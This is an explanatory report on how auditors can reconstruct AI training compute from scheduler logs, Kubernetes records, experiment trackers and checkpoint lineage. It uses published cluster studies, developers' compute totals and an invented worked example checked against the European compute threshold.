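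Kueue's records do not cover the whole cluster either. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs for AI, tells customers to allow for workloads that run outside Kueue and notes that Kueue does not check quotas against the nodes' actual capacity. The quotas could therefore add up to more or less than the true capacity, so the auditor needs an inventory of nodes for a completeness test (a check that jobs, idle time and downtime add up to the cluster's chip-hours).

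### Working out GPU-hours

With the records in hand, the calculation is simple:

GPU-hours = sum over Pods of (GPUs requested × hours from start to end)

The invented Pod held eight GPUs for 70 hours, or 560 GPU-hours. All 128 Pods held 1,024 GPUs, which gives 71,680 GPU-hours.

Suppose, though, that the job had first started on 4 May and run for 90 hours before Kueue evicted it to make room for a more urgent one. Six hours later it got its GPUs back and ran for another 70 hours. Kueue evicts a Job by suspending it, which removes its running Pods, and Kubernetes resets the Job's start time when it resumes. The surviving Job and Pods would therefore account for only the last 70 hours, or 44% of the true total of 1,024 × 160 = 163,840 GPU-hours. The auditor could tell from the Workload's eviction count that something was missing, but would need the audit log or an outside store of measurements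 to recover the first 90 hours.

The moment the scheduler assigns a Pod to a node is a better start time than the Pod's creation. A Pod may wait for hours after its creation without holding any GPUs, so counting from creation gives too high a figure. Once assigned, it holds its GPUs even while it downloads a large container image.

Adding up GPU requests can count the same chip more than once, because Nvidia's software can present one physical GPU as several so that small jobs can share it. Recent versions of Kubernetes also let Pods obtain GPUs through a separate object called a ResourceClaim, so the usual `nvidia.com/gpu` line may be absent. The auditor can take the GPU type from the node's labels or, if the cluster uses Kueue, from the hardware class Kueue assigned to the job.

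Most large operators also collect measurements, commonly with Prometheus, an open-source monitoring database. The kube-state-metrics add-on supplies each Pod's start time, completion time and resource requests, but leaves out users' own labels unless an administrator lists them. Nvidia's DCGM exporter reads each GPU's activity, memory use and power draw, and on Kubernetes it can attach the Pod's name and namespace to every reading. An auditor can use the name and namespace to match GPU readings to a job, but should match the times too, because a new Pod can take a deleted Pod's name.

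Like Slurm's `gpuutil`, these readings can show that a job was idle. The exporter can also report the share of time a chip's matrix units were active. This is closer to utilisation than the share of time the chip was busy, although it includes recomputation.

### If nobody kept a copy

Prometheus keeps data for only 15 days by default. Suppose an auditor arrives three months after the M7 run, the developer set a short time limit on finished Jobs, and nobody exported anything. The events, Pods, Job, Workload and chip readings are all gone. If the site also had no audit policy, there is no record of who submitted the run, how many GPUs it held or for how long. The auditor can then calculate only an upper limit on the run's compute, based on the number of chips and how many months the developer had them.

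Backups of etcd, which administrators often keep for disaster recovery, may help a little. A backup made during the run would contain the Job and Pods as they were at that moment. Nightly backups would include a weeks-long pretraining run many times but could easily miss a two-hour data-generation job.

A cloud provider may hold useful records outside the cluster. Google Cloud's *View audit logs* explains how customers of Cluster Director, its managed service for Slurm clusters, can look up when someone created, changed or deleted a cluster. Google's logging service also holds Slurm activity from the nodes. Records of a cluster's creation and deletion help establish how long the hardware was available, but not what ran on it.

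### In-house schedulers

Google runs its own data centres with Borg, the system from which Kubernetes took many of its ideas. In a 2015 paper, Google engineers wrote that Borg stores every job submission and task event, along with detailed resource use for each task, in a read-only database called Infrastore. Google uses it to charge teams, investigate failures and plan capacity. Such a database would probably be useful to an auditor, but the paper predates modern language models and does not describe records of their training.

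The public extracts contain much less. Google released a trace of eight Borg clusters for May 2019 that lists job submissions, priorities, parent jobs, and processor and memory use. Google replaced user and job names with opaque codes and scaled the resource figures. The trace has no measurements of AI chips. A researcher can follow one user's jobs through the month but cannot tell who the user was or whether any job trained a model.

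Meta described its training scheduler, MAST, in a 2024 paper. Engineers submit training jobs without choosing a data centre, and MAST selects the region that runs each job and where to place the training data. To do that, it must somehow link each job to the datasets it reads, which Slurm does not do. According to Meta's Llama 3 paper, MAST scheduled that model's training. Neither paper fully describes a stored job record or gives a retention period, so an auditor would have to ask Meta whether it keeps the link to datasets after a job ends.

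Far less is public about OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2021, OpenAI described running Kubernetes on 7,500 nodes, with nodes assigned to research teams and Prometheus collecting measurements. Its systems have probably changed a great deal since. Google and Amazon have named Anthropic as a user of their very large Kubernetes clusters. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published which labels it gives its jobs, how long it keeps job records, or how it connects jobs to a released model.

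### Experiment trackers

Researchers usually also keep their own records in an experiment tracker, which is software that stores the settings and results of each training run so that people can compare them. Two of the best known are MLflow, which is open source, and Weights & Biases, a commercial product that CoreWeave bought in 2025. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company that makes Neptune, another tracker.

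MLflow and Weights & Biases give each run a unique identifier and store its user, start and end times, settings and measured results. The settings might include the model's size, the dataset, the batch size and the checkpoint from which training started. If the code is stored in Git, a common system for tracking versions of code, the tracker can record the exact version. Weights & Biases can also save changes that the engineer had not yet committed.

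Either tracker can store checkpoints and other files with the run that produced them. Weights & Biases calls these files artifacts and lets engineers declare which ones each run used and created. If they do this consistently, an auditor can trace a released model back through its checkpoints to the first run. These declarations come from the developer and lack the protection of a signed provenance record.

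A tracker often reveals more about a job's purpose than the scheduler does because researchers have more reason to label their runs accurately there. A researcher who mislabels a run in the tracker may be unable to find it next month or may draw the wrong conclusion from it, while a vague job name doesn't affect how the scheduler allocates chips. The tracker's results are also useful. A loss that falls over 200,000 steps is strong evidence of training, and the auditor can use the number of tokens processed in the 6 × parameters × tokens estimate.

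However, the tracker is a poor source for chip time. In a distributed job, engineers often let only one process log to the tracker to avoid duplicate results, so the hardware readings may cover only one node. In the invented job, an auditor who took the GPU count from the tracker would use 8 instead of 1,024. The run's start and end times can also mislead. If an engineer resumes the same run after a crash, the interval between those times includes the period when nothing was running.

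If a tracker run is resumed after a crash, it can connect the crashed job to the job that replaced it, even though Slurm treats the two as unrelated. To match tracker runs to job records, the auditor needs an identifier that appears in both. A training program can copy Slurm's job number into its settings. On Kubernetes, the host name may be enough, since the host name of a Pod in an indexed Job combines the Job's name and the Pod's number.

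Logging to a tracker is voluntary. The engineer has to add it to the training program, chooses what to log, and can switch it off or keep the results on a local disk. The scheduler runs the job either way, so a cluster may have used thousands of GPU-hours on jobs with no tracker run. The auditor can find these jobs only by checking the job records for ones without a matching run.

A platform can make such logging more systematic, though not independent of the developer. UCloud's *Job Audit Log* describes a feature of a Danish research cloud that gives a job a small logging service and disables terminal access while the feature is on. The platform stamps each entry with the time and job number, but the application's developer decides whether to enable the feature and what the program writes to the log. The sample configuration deletes entries after 180 days.

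The table compares the four kinds of record. Slurm's entries assume that the site has turned accounting on.

| | Slurm | Kubernetes | In-house schedulers | Experiment trackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Login name and user number | Audit log only, which is off by default | Borg stores the job's owner; MAST's record format is not public | Tracker user, which may be a shared account |
| Purpose | Job name and account; other labels optional | Namespace, labels, queue and container arguments | Job names in Borg; MAST handles training jobs and their data | Settings, results, tags and notes, if logged |
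| Chip time | GPUs × elapsed time, if the site tracks GPUs | Add up GPU requests × duration over all Pods | Borg stores resource use per task; AI-chip records are not public | Often one node only; run times may include gaps |
| Checkpoint path | No field; sometimes in the command or script | No field; sometimes in the arguments, with storage volumes listed | Not public | Often in the settings or linked files, if logged |
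| Default retention | Indefinite | Events one hour; Jobs until deleted; Pods until deleted or over the limit | Not public | Generally until someone deletes the run |

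## What studies of real job logs and developers' own totals show

Several organisations have analysed their clusters' job records and published the results, usually to schedule jobs better or lose less work to crashes. A few developers have also added up the compute behind their own models. None of them was doing an audit, but they met many of the problems an auditor would.

### Sorting jobs by purpose

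*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) is the study closest to an auditor's task, though its records are now dated. It covers two clusters in Acme, the data centre of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the InternLM language models. The Seren cluster had 2,288 Nvidia A100 GPUs and a scheduler based on Slurm. Kalos had 2,416 of the same chips and a scheduler based on Kubernetes. Between March and August 2023, Seren ran about 664,000 GPU jobs and Kalos about 20,000.

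The researchers took each job's times, final status, requested chips and working directory from the scheduler database. They also had hardware readings taken every 15 seconds and, for some jobs, the program's printed output. They used each job's division and metadata, such as its name, to classify its purpose as pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, debugging or work on multimodal models (which handle images as well as text). They labelled jobs that fitted none of these categories "Other".

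In Kalos, pretraining made up 3.2% of GPU jobs and 94.0% of GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time. Debugging and unclassified jobs together used the remaining 5.2% of GPU time, so the unclassified jobs could not have changed a total for Kalos by much.

Training compute is harder to reconstruct for Seren. The pretraining category took 69.5% of its GPU time, and all other categories, including unclassified jobs, took the remaining 30.5%. The multimodal category also included some pretraining, which an auditor who added up only the jobs labelled "pretraining" would have missed.

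The study gives no error rate for the sorting, and it covered fewer clusters than an audit would. The researchers left out Acme's clusters for other fields, such as autonomous driving. The laboratory served its finished models from a separate cluster, and any jobs that generated training data there would be missing from the trace.

Researchers still normally sort jobs by name. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) applied keyword rules to job metadata to divide an academic cluster's jobs into training, batch inference, serving and "others". Such rules are reasonable for research on energy use, where nobody gains from a misleading job name, but an auditor can't rule out that someone does.

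### A few large jobs take most of the GPU time

Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used over 96% of GPU time in Kalos. Single-GPU jobs, though far more numerous, used less than 2%. An auditor could have concentrated on the pretraining jobs, which numbered only about 640.

Large jobs took a smaller share of GPU time on clusters that did more varied work. In *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied four clusters in Helios, a data centre of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. They used Slurm's `sacct` command to collect records of 3.36 million jobs from April to September 2020. Many of the jobs were for computer vision, and about half used no GPU. Jobs on eight or more GPUs took around 60% of GPU time.

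Meta's research clusters fell between Helios and Kalos. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of Slurm records from RSC-1, a general cluster with about 16,000 A100s, and RSC-2, which had about 8,000 and was used mainly for vision research. The records covered 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took 66% of GPU time on RSC-1 and 52% on RSC-2.

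Few newer studies describe a cluster devoted to large language models. One exception is *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), which covers an 800-GPU Slurm cluster in Japan that a single project was using at the time to build a medical language model. Jobs on 17 or more nodes (at least 136 GPUs) made up 3.3% of all jobs but used 73.3% of GPU time.

| Cluster | Period | GPUs | Share of GPU time in large jobs |
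|---|---|---|---|
| Helios (four clusters) | April–September 2020 | 6,416 | About 60% in jobs of 8 or more GPUs |
| Kalos | March–August 2023 | 2,416 | Over 96% in jobs of 256 or more |
| RSC-1 | 11 months, published 2024 | About 16,000 | 66% in jobs of 256 or more |
| RSC-2 | 11 months, published 2024 | About 8,000 | 52% in jobs of 256 or more |
| SAKURAONE | December 2024–March 2025 | 800 | 73.3% in jobs of 136 or more |

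The table shows that an auditor can't apply one cluster's cut-off to another. Ignoring every job below 256 GPUs would have missed less than 4% of GPU time on Kalos and almost half on RSC-2. The table does not show a trend, because the definitions of a large job differ. The work that belongs to a model may also be less concentrated now than it was in 2023, because more synthetic data is in use.

The SAKURAONE project also shows that a cluster's logs can omit compute used to train a model. The project had the whole cluster, so an auditor would hardly have needed project codes. But the team had started from two existing models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and trained them further, so most of the compute behind the results was probably used on other companies' machines.

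### Most GPU time belongs to jobs that did not complete

Adding up only the jobs that Slurm marks as completed would have captured 20–30% of the GPU time in Acme. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that about 40% of jobs failed. Most of them failed early, and the failed jobs together used only about 10% of GPU resources. Users cancelled about 7% of jobs, and those jobs used over 60% of GPU resources.

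Konishi and colleagues found the same pattern in Japan. Cancelled jobs used 73.5% of GPU time, while failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but used 0.3% of GPU time. They explain that engineers often can't predict how many steps a large run will need, so they set a high maximum and stop the job once the model is no longer improving. Slurm may therefore record a successful training run as "cancelled".

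Acme's users also cancelled pretraining jobs when the loss (the model's prediction error) suddenly jumped, then adjusted settings and continued from a checkpoint. Other jobs hung after a hardware fault without printing an error, and held their chips until someone noticed and cancelled them. An auditor can't tell from the scheduler's status field whether a job finished training a model, was paused, or left chips idle for a week, but can usually tell from the training program's own output.

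Even the "failed" category is an unreliable count of hardware faults. On SAKURAONE, some hardware faults led users to cancel jobs by hand, so Slurm did not record those jobs as failures. The operators' list of 21 faults came from Slack messages, and its timestamps were too imprecise to calculate failure rates.

### Putting interrupted runs back together

Meta's clusters limited each job to seven days, so a pretraining run lasting several weeks had to be split into several jobs. After two hours, a job could also lose its chips to a higher-priority one. If a health check found a faulty node and ended a job, the system requeued the job under the same job number.

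Kokolis and colleagues dealt with this by grouping jobs into "job runs". A job run is a set of jobs that belong to the same training task, even if their job numbers differ. This is the unit an auditor wants, but the paper does not state the rule for deciding that two jobs belonged to the same task. Staff at Meta could presumably recognise a colleague's naming habits or ask, but an outsider would need a written rule and a way to test it.

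The failure rate determines how many pieces there are to find. Kokolis and colleagues model the average time between failures of a job as:

average time between failures = 1 / (number of nodes × failures per node per day)

RSC-1 had about 6.5 failures per thousand node-days. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 eight-GPU nodes, would fail about every 1.8 hours and stop about 400 times in a 30-day run. This is a projection, since the largest jobs in the data used around 4,000 GPUs. It is also specific to RSC-1, as RSC-2 failed about a third as often.

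Each stop adds GPU-hours without moving the training forward. Besides the time it takes to restart, the run repeats half a checkpoint interval's work on average. For a long run that spends little time in the queue, the productive share of its time is roughly:

productive share = 1 − nodes × failure rate × (restart time + half the checkpoint interval)

Suppose a run fills 2,000 nodes of RSC-1, takes five minutes to restart and saves a checkpoint every hour. It fails 13 times a day and loses 35 minutes each time, or about 32% of the day. With a checkpoint every five minutes, the loss falls to about 7%. So two developers could train the same model on the same chips and record GPU-hours that differ by more than a third.

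Actual losses at Meta were probably smaller. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that runs of a day or more on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs of RSC-1 were productive over 90% of the time, even counting time in the queue as lost. Although they had records of 150 million GPU-hours, they could not reliably track repeated work or restart time across the clusters, so their estimate assumes hourly checkpoints and five-minute restarts.

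The Acme researchers came closer to measuring it for two early pretraining runs, of models with 104 billion and 123 billion parameters. From the training logs, they extracted each submission's start and end times and its first and last step numbers. The step numbers can be used to identify repeated work. If one submission stops at step 12,000 and the next begins at 11,500, the run has repeated 500 steps. The 104-billion run lost a substantial amount of progress this way. The 123-billion run, a month later, lost less after the team saved checkpoints more often and added a way to save progress before stopping a job.

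Schedulers can also report interrupted jobs differently. A plain Slurm query leaves out earlier attempts, whereas Microsoft's Philly cluster added retries into a single duration. In Philly's 2017 trace, the longest job appears to have lasted about 60 days over three attempts, although the successful attempt took only about 25 days. When Hu and colleagues, who compared the trace with Helios, treated each attempt as a separate job, the average duration fell from 28,329 seconds to 17,398.

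Meta's published totals are consistent with one another, so they pass a rough completeness test. About 24,000 GPUs running for 335 days would provide 193 million GPU-hours. Kokolis and colleagues report that the clusters were 83% and 85% utilised on average, which implies about 162 million GPU-hours of use and fits their "over 150 million". Their average of 11,600 jobs a day likewise gives 3.9 million jobs. An auditor would want the same calculation for each week, using node inventories instead of round numbers.

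### A busy chip may be doing little arithmetic

On SAKURAONE, jobs on 17 to 32 nodes had a median "GPU utilisation" of 98.4%, meaning the share of time the GPUs were busy. When Konishi and colleagues ran a standard training benchmark on the same cluster, the chips achieved between 36% and 41% of their peak arithmetic rate. Using 98.4% in the hardware formula instead of the benchmark rate would more than double the compute estimate.

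Acme had a similar gap. Median GPU utilisation was 97% on Seren and 99% on Kalos, but median activity in the streaming multiprocessors, the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic, was only about 40%.

Small jobs tend to be even less efficient. SAKURAONE's one-node and two-node jobs had median GPU utilisation of 23.4% and 17.7%, because preparing data and testing models often leaves the GPU waiting for other hardware. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports several months of measurements from a 319-GPU university cluster, where half of all jobs averaged below 5% on the streaming-multiprocessor measure. An auditor who applies the utilisation figure from a large pretraining job to every job in a project will overestimate the total. The error is small where large jobs dominate but could be considerable on a cluster like RSC-2.

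Starting a job also uses allocated time. *BootSeer* (2025) studied this overhead in one week of records from a large organisation's production cluster. The records covered more than 28,000 jobs that requested over 700,000 GPUs in total, so even a few minutes of startup per job adds up to tens of thousands of GPU-hours a week.

### What developers count when they add up their own compute

Most published totals cover only the final training run. The best known, from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, is 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. It covers pretraining, extending the length of text the model could handle, and post-training. DeepSeek said the total excluded earlier research and experiments, but did not say how much compute those used.

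The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that publishes its models' data and code, has twice estimated the excluded development compute. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) covers a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The project used 1.65 million GPU-hours, of which 680,000 (41%) went to development, spread over 813 runs. About 70% of the development cost came from runs with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The institute's later work puts the development share at about half.

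The second estimate, in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), covers the compute used for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has one version that follows instructions directly and another that reasons at length first. The final runs took 1.49 million H100-hours and development took 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the 8.34 million total. Development's share was double that in the first estimate.

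Most of the increase came from the extra training stages. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining but more than 91% in every post-training stage, because the final runs were short and the team tried many alternatives first. Morrison and colleagues cite Denain and Wu's estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for only 10–23% of research compute spending at three major AI companies. The Olmo 3 figures are consistent with that estimate, though spending is an indirect measure of compute.

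The choice of what to count can therefore matter more than any error in the records. At the European Commission's illustrative 50% utilisation, the final runs for Olmo 3 used about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the full 8.34 million hours come to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, more than five times as much. The second figure is too high, partly because the chips updating the model during reinforcement learning sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to generate answers. It also covers several models.

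An auditor of Olmo 3 could also miss a whole category of compute. The team trained the model on a cluster in Texas but generated its synthetic data on Frontier, an American government supercomputer with AMD chips. The Texas records would not include the 4.87 million GPU-hours this took. Each of Frontier's MI250X chips contains two processors, and Morrison and colleagues counted each processor as a GPU, so the figure corresponds to about 2.4 million chip-hours. They report these hours separately from the H100-hours because the two kinds of chip are not directly comparable, though one table adds them together for a total of about 13.2 million.

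Auditors can also overcount by adding up totals for models that share training. The reasoning and instruction-following versions of each Olmo 3 model share a base, which took 1.12 million GPU-hours for the larger size. The compute total for each released model has to include its base. The totals for the four released models are each correct, but they add up to 2.85 million GPU-hours, almost twice what the final runs used, because the sum counts each base twice.

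Morrison and colleagues wanted to measure environmental impact, so they sampled each GPU's power several times a second and grouped failed runs, hyperparameter searches and data experiments under "development". The published categories therefore do not separate failed runs from exploratory experiments, which a regulator may treat differently. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) distinguishes more between them for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and covers everything from early experiments to final ablations (runs that remove or change one component to see what it contributes). Failed runs were ten times as frequent as ablations but less compute-intensive. Across the project, 13% of runs used nearly 90% of the compute.

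Apertus, an open Swiss language model, is closer in size to the models that regulators care about. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main run of the 70-billion-parameter version used about 6 million GPU-hours, and that training it on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team calls the GPU-hour figure an underestimate because it omits failures, downtime, time spent loading weights and the effects of early performance problems.

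The omissions could be large. The team estimates that training would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads, if the system were already set up. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, 47% more than the figure for the main run. The total in a scheduler's records would probably be closer to the higher figure.

The compute estimate for Apertus also depends heavily on utilisation. Its chips have the same 16-bit peak as an H100, so 6 million GPU-hours at 50% utilisation would give 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold. The team's own FLOP figure is well under the threshold and implies a utilisation of about 32%, which is plausible for a run of this size. An auditor who had only the scheduler's records and assumed 50%, as in the Commission's example, could have wrongly placed the model above the threshold.

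BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that an international research collaboration released in 2022, was an early subject of this kind of accounting. According to Morrison and colleagues, Luccioni and colleagues' footprint study counted the cluster's idle power and the manufacture of its hardware as well as the electricity used in training. Konishi and colleagues give the usual figure for the training run, 1.08 million GPU-hours, and say it used 384 A100s for 3.5 months. Running 384 GPUs for that long comes to about 980,000 GPU-hours, which is 9% less. Rounding the duration or including spare machines could explain the difference, and the job records would show the actual cause.

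### How much an outsider could repeat

For most models, nobody outside the developer has the figures to do even that multiplication. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) used a database of models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and could estimate GPU-hours for only 26% of them. For 131 models, or 15%, the GPU-hours came from the training time and the number of chips. For another 103, they came from an estimate of training FLOP and the type of chip, so an auditor can't use them to check the FLOP. Thirty of the 234 models started from an existing model, and their GPU-hours left out the training of the original.

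Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime released their job traces publicly, which makes them easier to reuse. But the traces are anonymised; Helios, for example, replaces team names with codes such as "vc6YE". A reader can recalculate how much GPU time large jobs took, but can't ask the engineer whether a particular job was pretraining or find the checkpoint it produced.

All these organisations chose to publish, and their staff had full access to the systems and little reason to hide anything. No outsider appears to have used a developer's raw job records to check the published total against a regulator's definition. The Olmo and Apertus teams already publish their data and training code, so either would be a good first candidate for such a check. The team could give an independent auditor its scheduler database without the published total, then compare the auditor's total with its own.

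## Linking jobs to a model's lineage and adding up the compute

An auditor with a developer's job records still has to work out which jobs produced the model. Checkpoint files are a better guide than project codes and job names. A training job usually loads one checkpoint and writes others, so the auditor can start at the released weights and trace the checkpoints back through the jobs that wrote them.

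### Working back from the released weights

A model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints, datasets and jobs from which it descends. It forms a graph with two kinds of node, jobs and files. An arrow runs from a file to each job that read it, and from a job to each file it wrote. The auditor goes through the graph backwards:

1. Find the stored file that matches the released weights, and the job that wrote it.
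2. Find the checkpoint that this job loaded and the datasets it read.
3. Find the jobs that wrote those files, and repeat.
4. Stop on each branch at a job that started from random weights, or at a file that came from outside the company.

The auditor then adds up the compute of every job on the list, counting each job once even if the search reaches it more than once. For example, if the developer merged two checkpoints that share a base, the search reaches the base's pretraining run twice.

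Only part of a job may belong in the total. Suppose a pretraining run saved checkpoints at steps 400,000 and 480,000, and the next stage started from the earlier one. The last 80,000 steps contributed nothing to the released weights. The European rules seem to leave them out, while Casper and colleagues would include them as an abandoned branch. Either way, the auditor needs the step number of each checkpoint and the name of the job that wrote it.

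Auditors can also use the graph to correct wrong job labels. An evaluation job reads a checkpoint and writes scores. If a job's project code marks it as evaluation but it wrote weights that the released model descends from, it was a training job.

How far the auditor traces a model's training data depends on the purpose of the count. To determine whether a model has systemic risk, the auditor includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that contributed directly to updating the model's parameters, so the auditor can trace just the weights and ignore the jobs that generated data.

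### What connects a job to a checkpoint

Slurm and Kubernetes have no field for a checkpoint, so the evidence for each arrow comes mostly from the training program's output, the file system and any experiment tracker. The strongest evidence is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string. The table lists the evidence roughly from strongest to weakest.

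| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Matching file hashes, recorded at saving and at loading | Both jobs handled exactly the same file | Exists only if the program calculated it at the time |
| Save and load messages in the program's output | A job read or wrote a named checkpoint at a known step | The output is usually an ordinary text file, which people can edit or delete |
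| Shared run identifier | The engineer treated two jobs as one run | Someone may have copied it along with old settings |
| Path in the command or settings | The job was set to read from that place | The contents may have changed since |
| Timestamps | A job was running when the file appeared | Copying can reset them, and other jobs were running too |
| Code version | Both jobs ran the same program | Unrelated jobs often share it |
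| Owner | The same account ran the job and owns the file | Automated pipelines share accounts |

Weak pieces of evidence are much stronger in combination. If one job last saved at step 212,000 and another job with the same code started at step 212,000 from the same directory ten minutes later, the second job very likely continued the first.

NVIDIA's *NMC Autonomous Job Recovery User Guide* describes a service that restarts failed training jobs on Slurm clusters. The service requires the Slurm job number in the log's file name and a timestamp on every line. An optional library also logs each checkpoint save with its directory and iteration number. An auditor can use such a log to link a job record to a specific checkpoint directory and training iteration.

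The guide's sample log line includes a throughput of 386.7 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, which would be 39% of an H100's 16-bit peak. An auditor should check where such a figure came from, because the guide's sample code sends a fixed value of 100, with a note that the engineer should replace it. A log that lists exactly 100 for every job probably contains the placeholder.

Engineers have to enrol each job in the service, so its logs may not cover every run. They do this by putting a setting in Slurm's comment field, and the guide forbids any other comment. An auditor will therefore find restart instructions where the engineer might otherwise have described the job.

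### Where the trail breaks

One checkpoint of a large model can take terabytes of storage, so training programs often delete old checkpoints or save over them. A path such as `/ckpt/m8/latest` may have held a dozen different sets of weights in a week. The auditor has to compare a job's start time with the earlier save messages to establish which set it loaded. Checkpoints in a renamed directory are easier to trace, as long as someone recorded their hashes.

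Copying a checkpoint to another cluster changes its path and often its timestamps. An exact copy keeps its hash, but Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that the hash no longer matches after any change to the weights. Engineers commonly make such a change when they move or release a checkpoint, for example by converting 32-bit weights to 16-bit. The auditor can often still match the two files by running the same conversion on the older one and comparing hashes, because conversion, unlike training, normally gives the same output each time.

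If the first checkpoint came from another company, the auditor may have to use a published figure for its training compute or estimate it as 6 × parameters × tokens.

A merged model combines the weights of two or more parent models, for example by averaging them. Merging can take minutes on a CPU, so it may leave no GPU job in the logs. On a plain reading of the European rules, all of a parent's training compute counts even if the parent supplied only 5% of the mixture, so an auditor who misses one merge could miss a whole pretraining run.

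An auditor can't trace distillation or synthetic data through model weights, because the new model learns from another model's outputs. The compute used to generate non-public data still counts under the European rules, and it can be large. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) generated 4 trillion tokens, and the developer discarded half of them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 4 trillion took 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of the European threshold. Engineers filter, shuffle and reformat such data before training, which changes the file hashes, so the auditor needs the data pipeline's list of which files went into which dataset.

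Experiments that helped the developer choose a learning rate or data mixture may share neither weights nor data with the released model, in which case the graph doesn't link them to it. This matters mainly for a wider count such as Casper and colleagues'. For that count, the auditor would have to find these jobs by project code, person and date.

An engineer can in principle regenerate an ordinary program's lost build log by compiling the program again. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that this is impossible for a checkpoint because training isn't deterministic, so the experiment record is the only authoritative account of how the checkpoint was made. This is slightly overstated, since tests on the weights can recover some of a model's ancestry, though not how many chips each ancestor's training used or for how long.

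### A worked example

Suppose the developer of an invented model, M8, reports training compute of 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure comes from one pretraining run on 4,096 H100s, which lasted 60 days at 40% utilisation:

GPU-hours = 4,096 × 60 × 24 = 5.90 million

training compute = 5.90 million × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If M8 has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, the other common formula gives the same result for 14 trillion training tokens. The auditor can compare the 14 trillion with the token count in the program's logs.

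The pretraining job is easy to find, but the released weights don't match its last checkpoint. They match a file that a later job wrote, and the developer had booked that job to an evaluation account:

```
random weights
  -> pretraining job (account: lm-core)
  -> /ckpt/m8/step-480000
  -> job "m8-long" (account: evaluation)
  -> /ckpt/m8-long/final
  -> released weights
```

The later job's output shows that it loaded the pretraining checkpoint and continued training for 45 days on 2,048 chips. This is continued pretraining, which resumes the same kind of training from an existing checkpoint, often with different data. The job's utilisation was 35%.

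| Stage | GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.90 million | 40% | 8.40 × 10²⁴ |
| Continued pretraining, booked as evaluation | 2.21 million | 35% | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 8.11 million | | 1.12 × 10²⁵ |

M8 is now above the European threshold of 10²⁵. The developer might object that the pretraining hours include steps repeated after crashes. The auditor can measure these from the step numbers in the logs, as the Acme researchers did.

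If 5% of the pretraining was repeated, removing it leaves 7.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that stage and 1.07 × 10²⁵ in total, which is still above the threshold. To fall below it, the developer would have to show that about 14% of the pretraining didn't count.

The first total is 33% above the reported figure, just outside the 30% margin of error, while the total without repeated steps is 28% above it and so just within the margin. But a developer that knew about the second job could hardly claim that leaving it out was an estimation error.

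#### If utilisation is uncertain

The result is less certain if the auditor has only the job records and has to assume a utilisation. Assuming 30% to 50% for pretraining gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that stage. Adding the continued pretraining, at 35% utilisation, brings the total to between 9.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total crosses the threshold when pretraining utilisation is about 34.5%, so the auditor couldn't tell from chips and hours alone whether M8 was above it.

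Even that range may be too high for some models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia B300 chips. The average over all executed steps was lower, at 18%, because the program ran slowly while warming up after each restart. A later stage, which trained on longer texts, had a median of 13.7%. An auditor who assumed 50% for Beam's pretraining would overestimate its compute nearly threefold.

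Job records cover a job's whole duration, so the utilisation figure has to be an average over that duration. If M8's 40% utilisation described only steady running, and its whole-job average was lower in the same proportion as Beam's, pretraining would come to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total to 9.96 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because a job may alternate between generating answers and updating weights. *Planner-R1* (2025) estimates the compute of such training by adding up the update steps:

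update compute = sum over steps of (utilisation × peak FLOP per second × chips × seconds spent updating)

This leaves out generating the answers and the pass in which a reference copy of the model assigns probabilities to them. An auditor who used it unchanged would undercount, because the generated answers appear to qualify as non-public synthetic data under the European rules. Applying the updates' utilisation to the job's full duration is no better, because generation may run at a very different rate.

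#### Hours that no link explains

The search finds only jobs whose links have survived. Auditors can account for the rest using the total number of chip-hours. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a data centre that keeps a registry of what its chips did, which inspectors check until the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. The proposal concerns agreements between states, but the arithmetic works equally well for a company.

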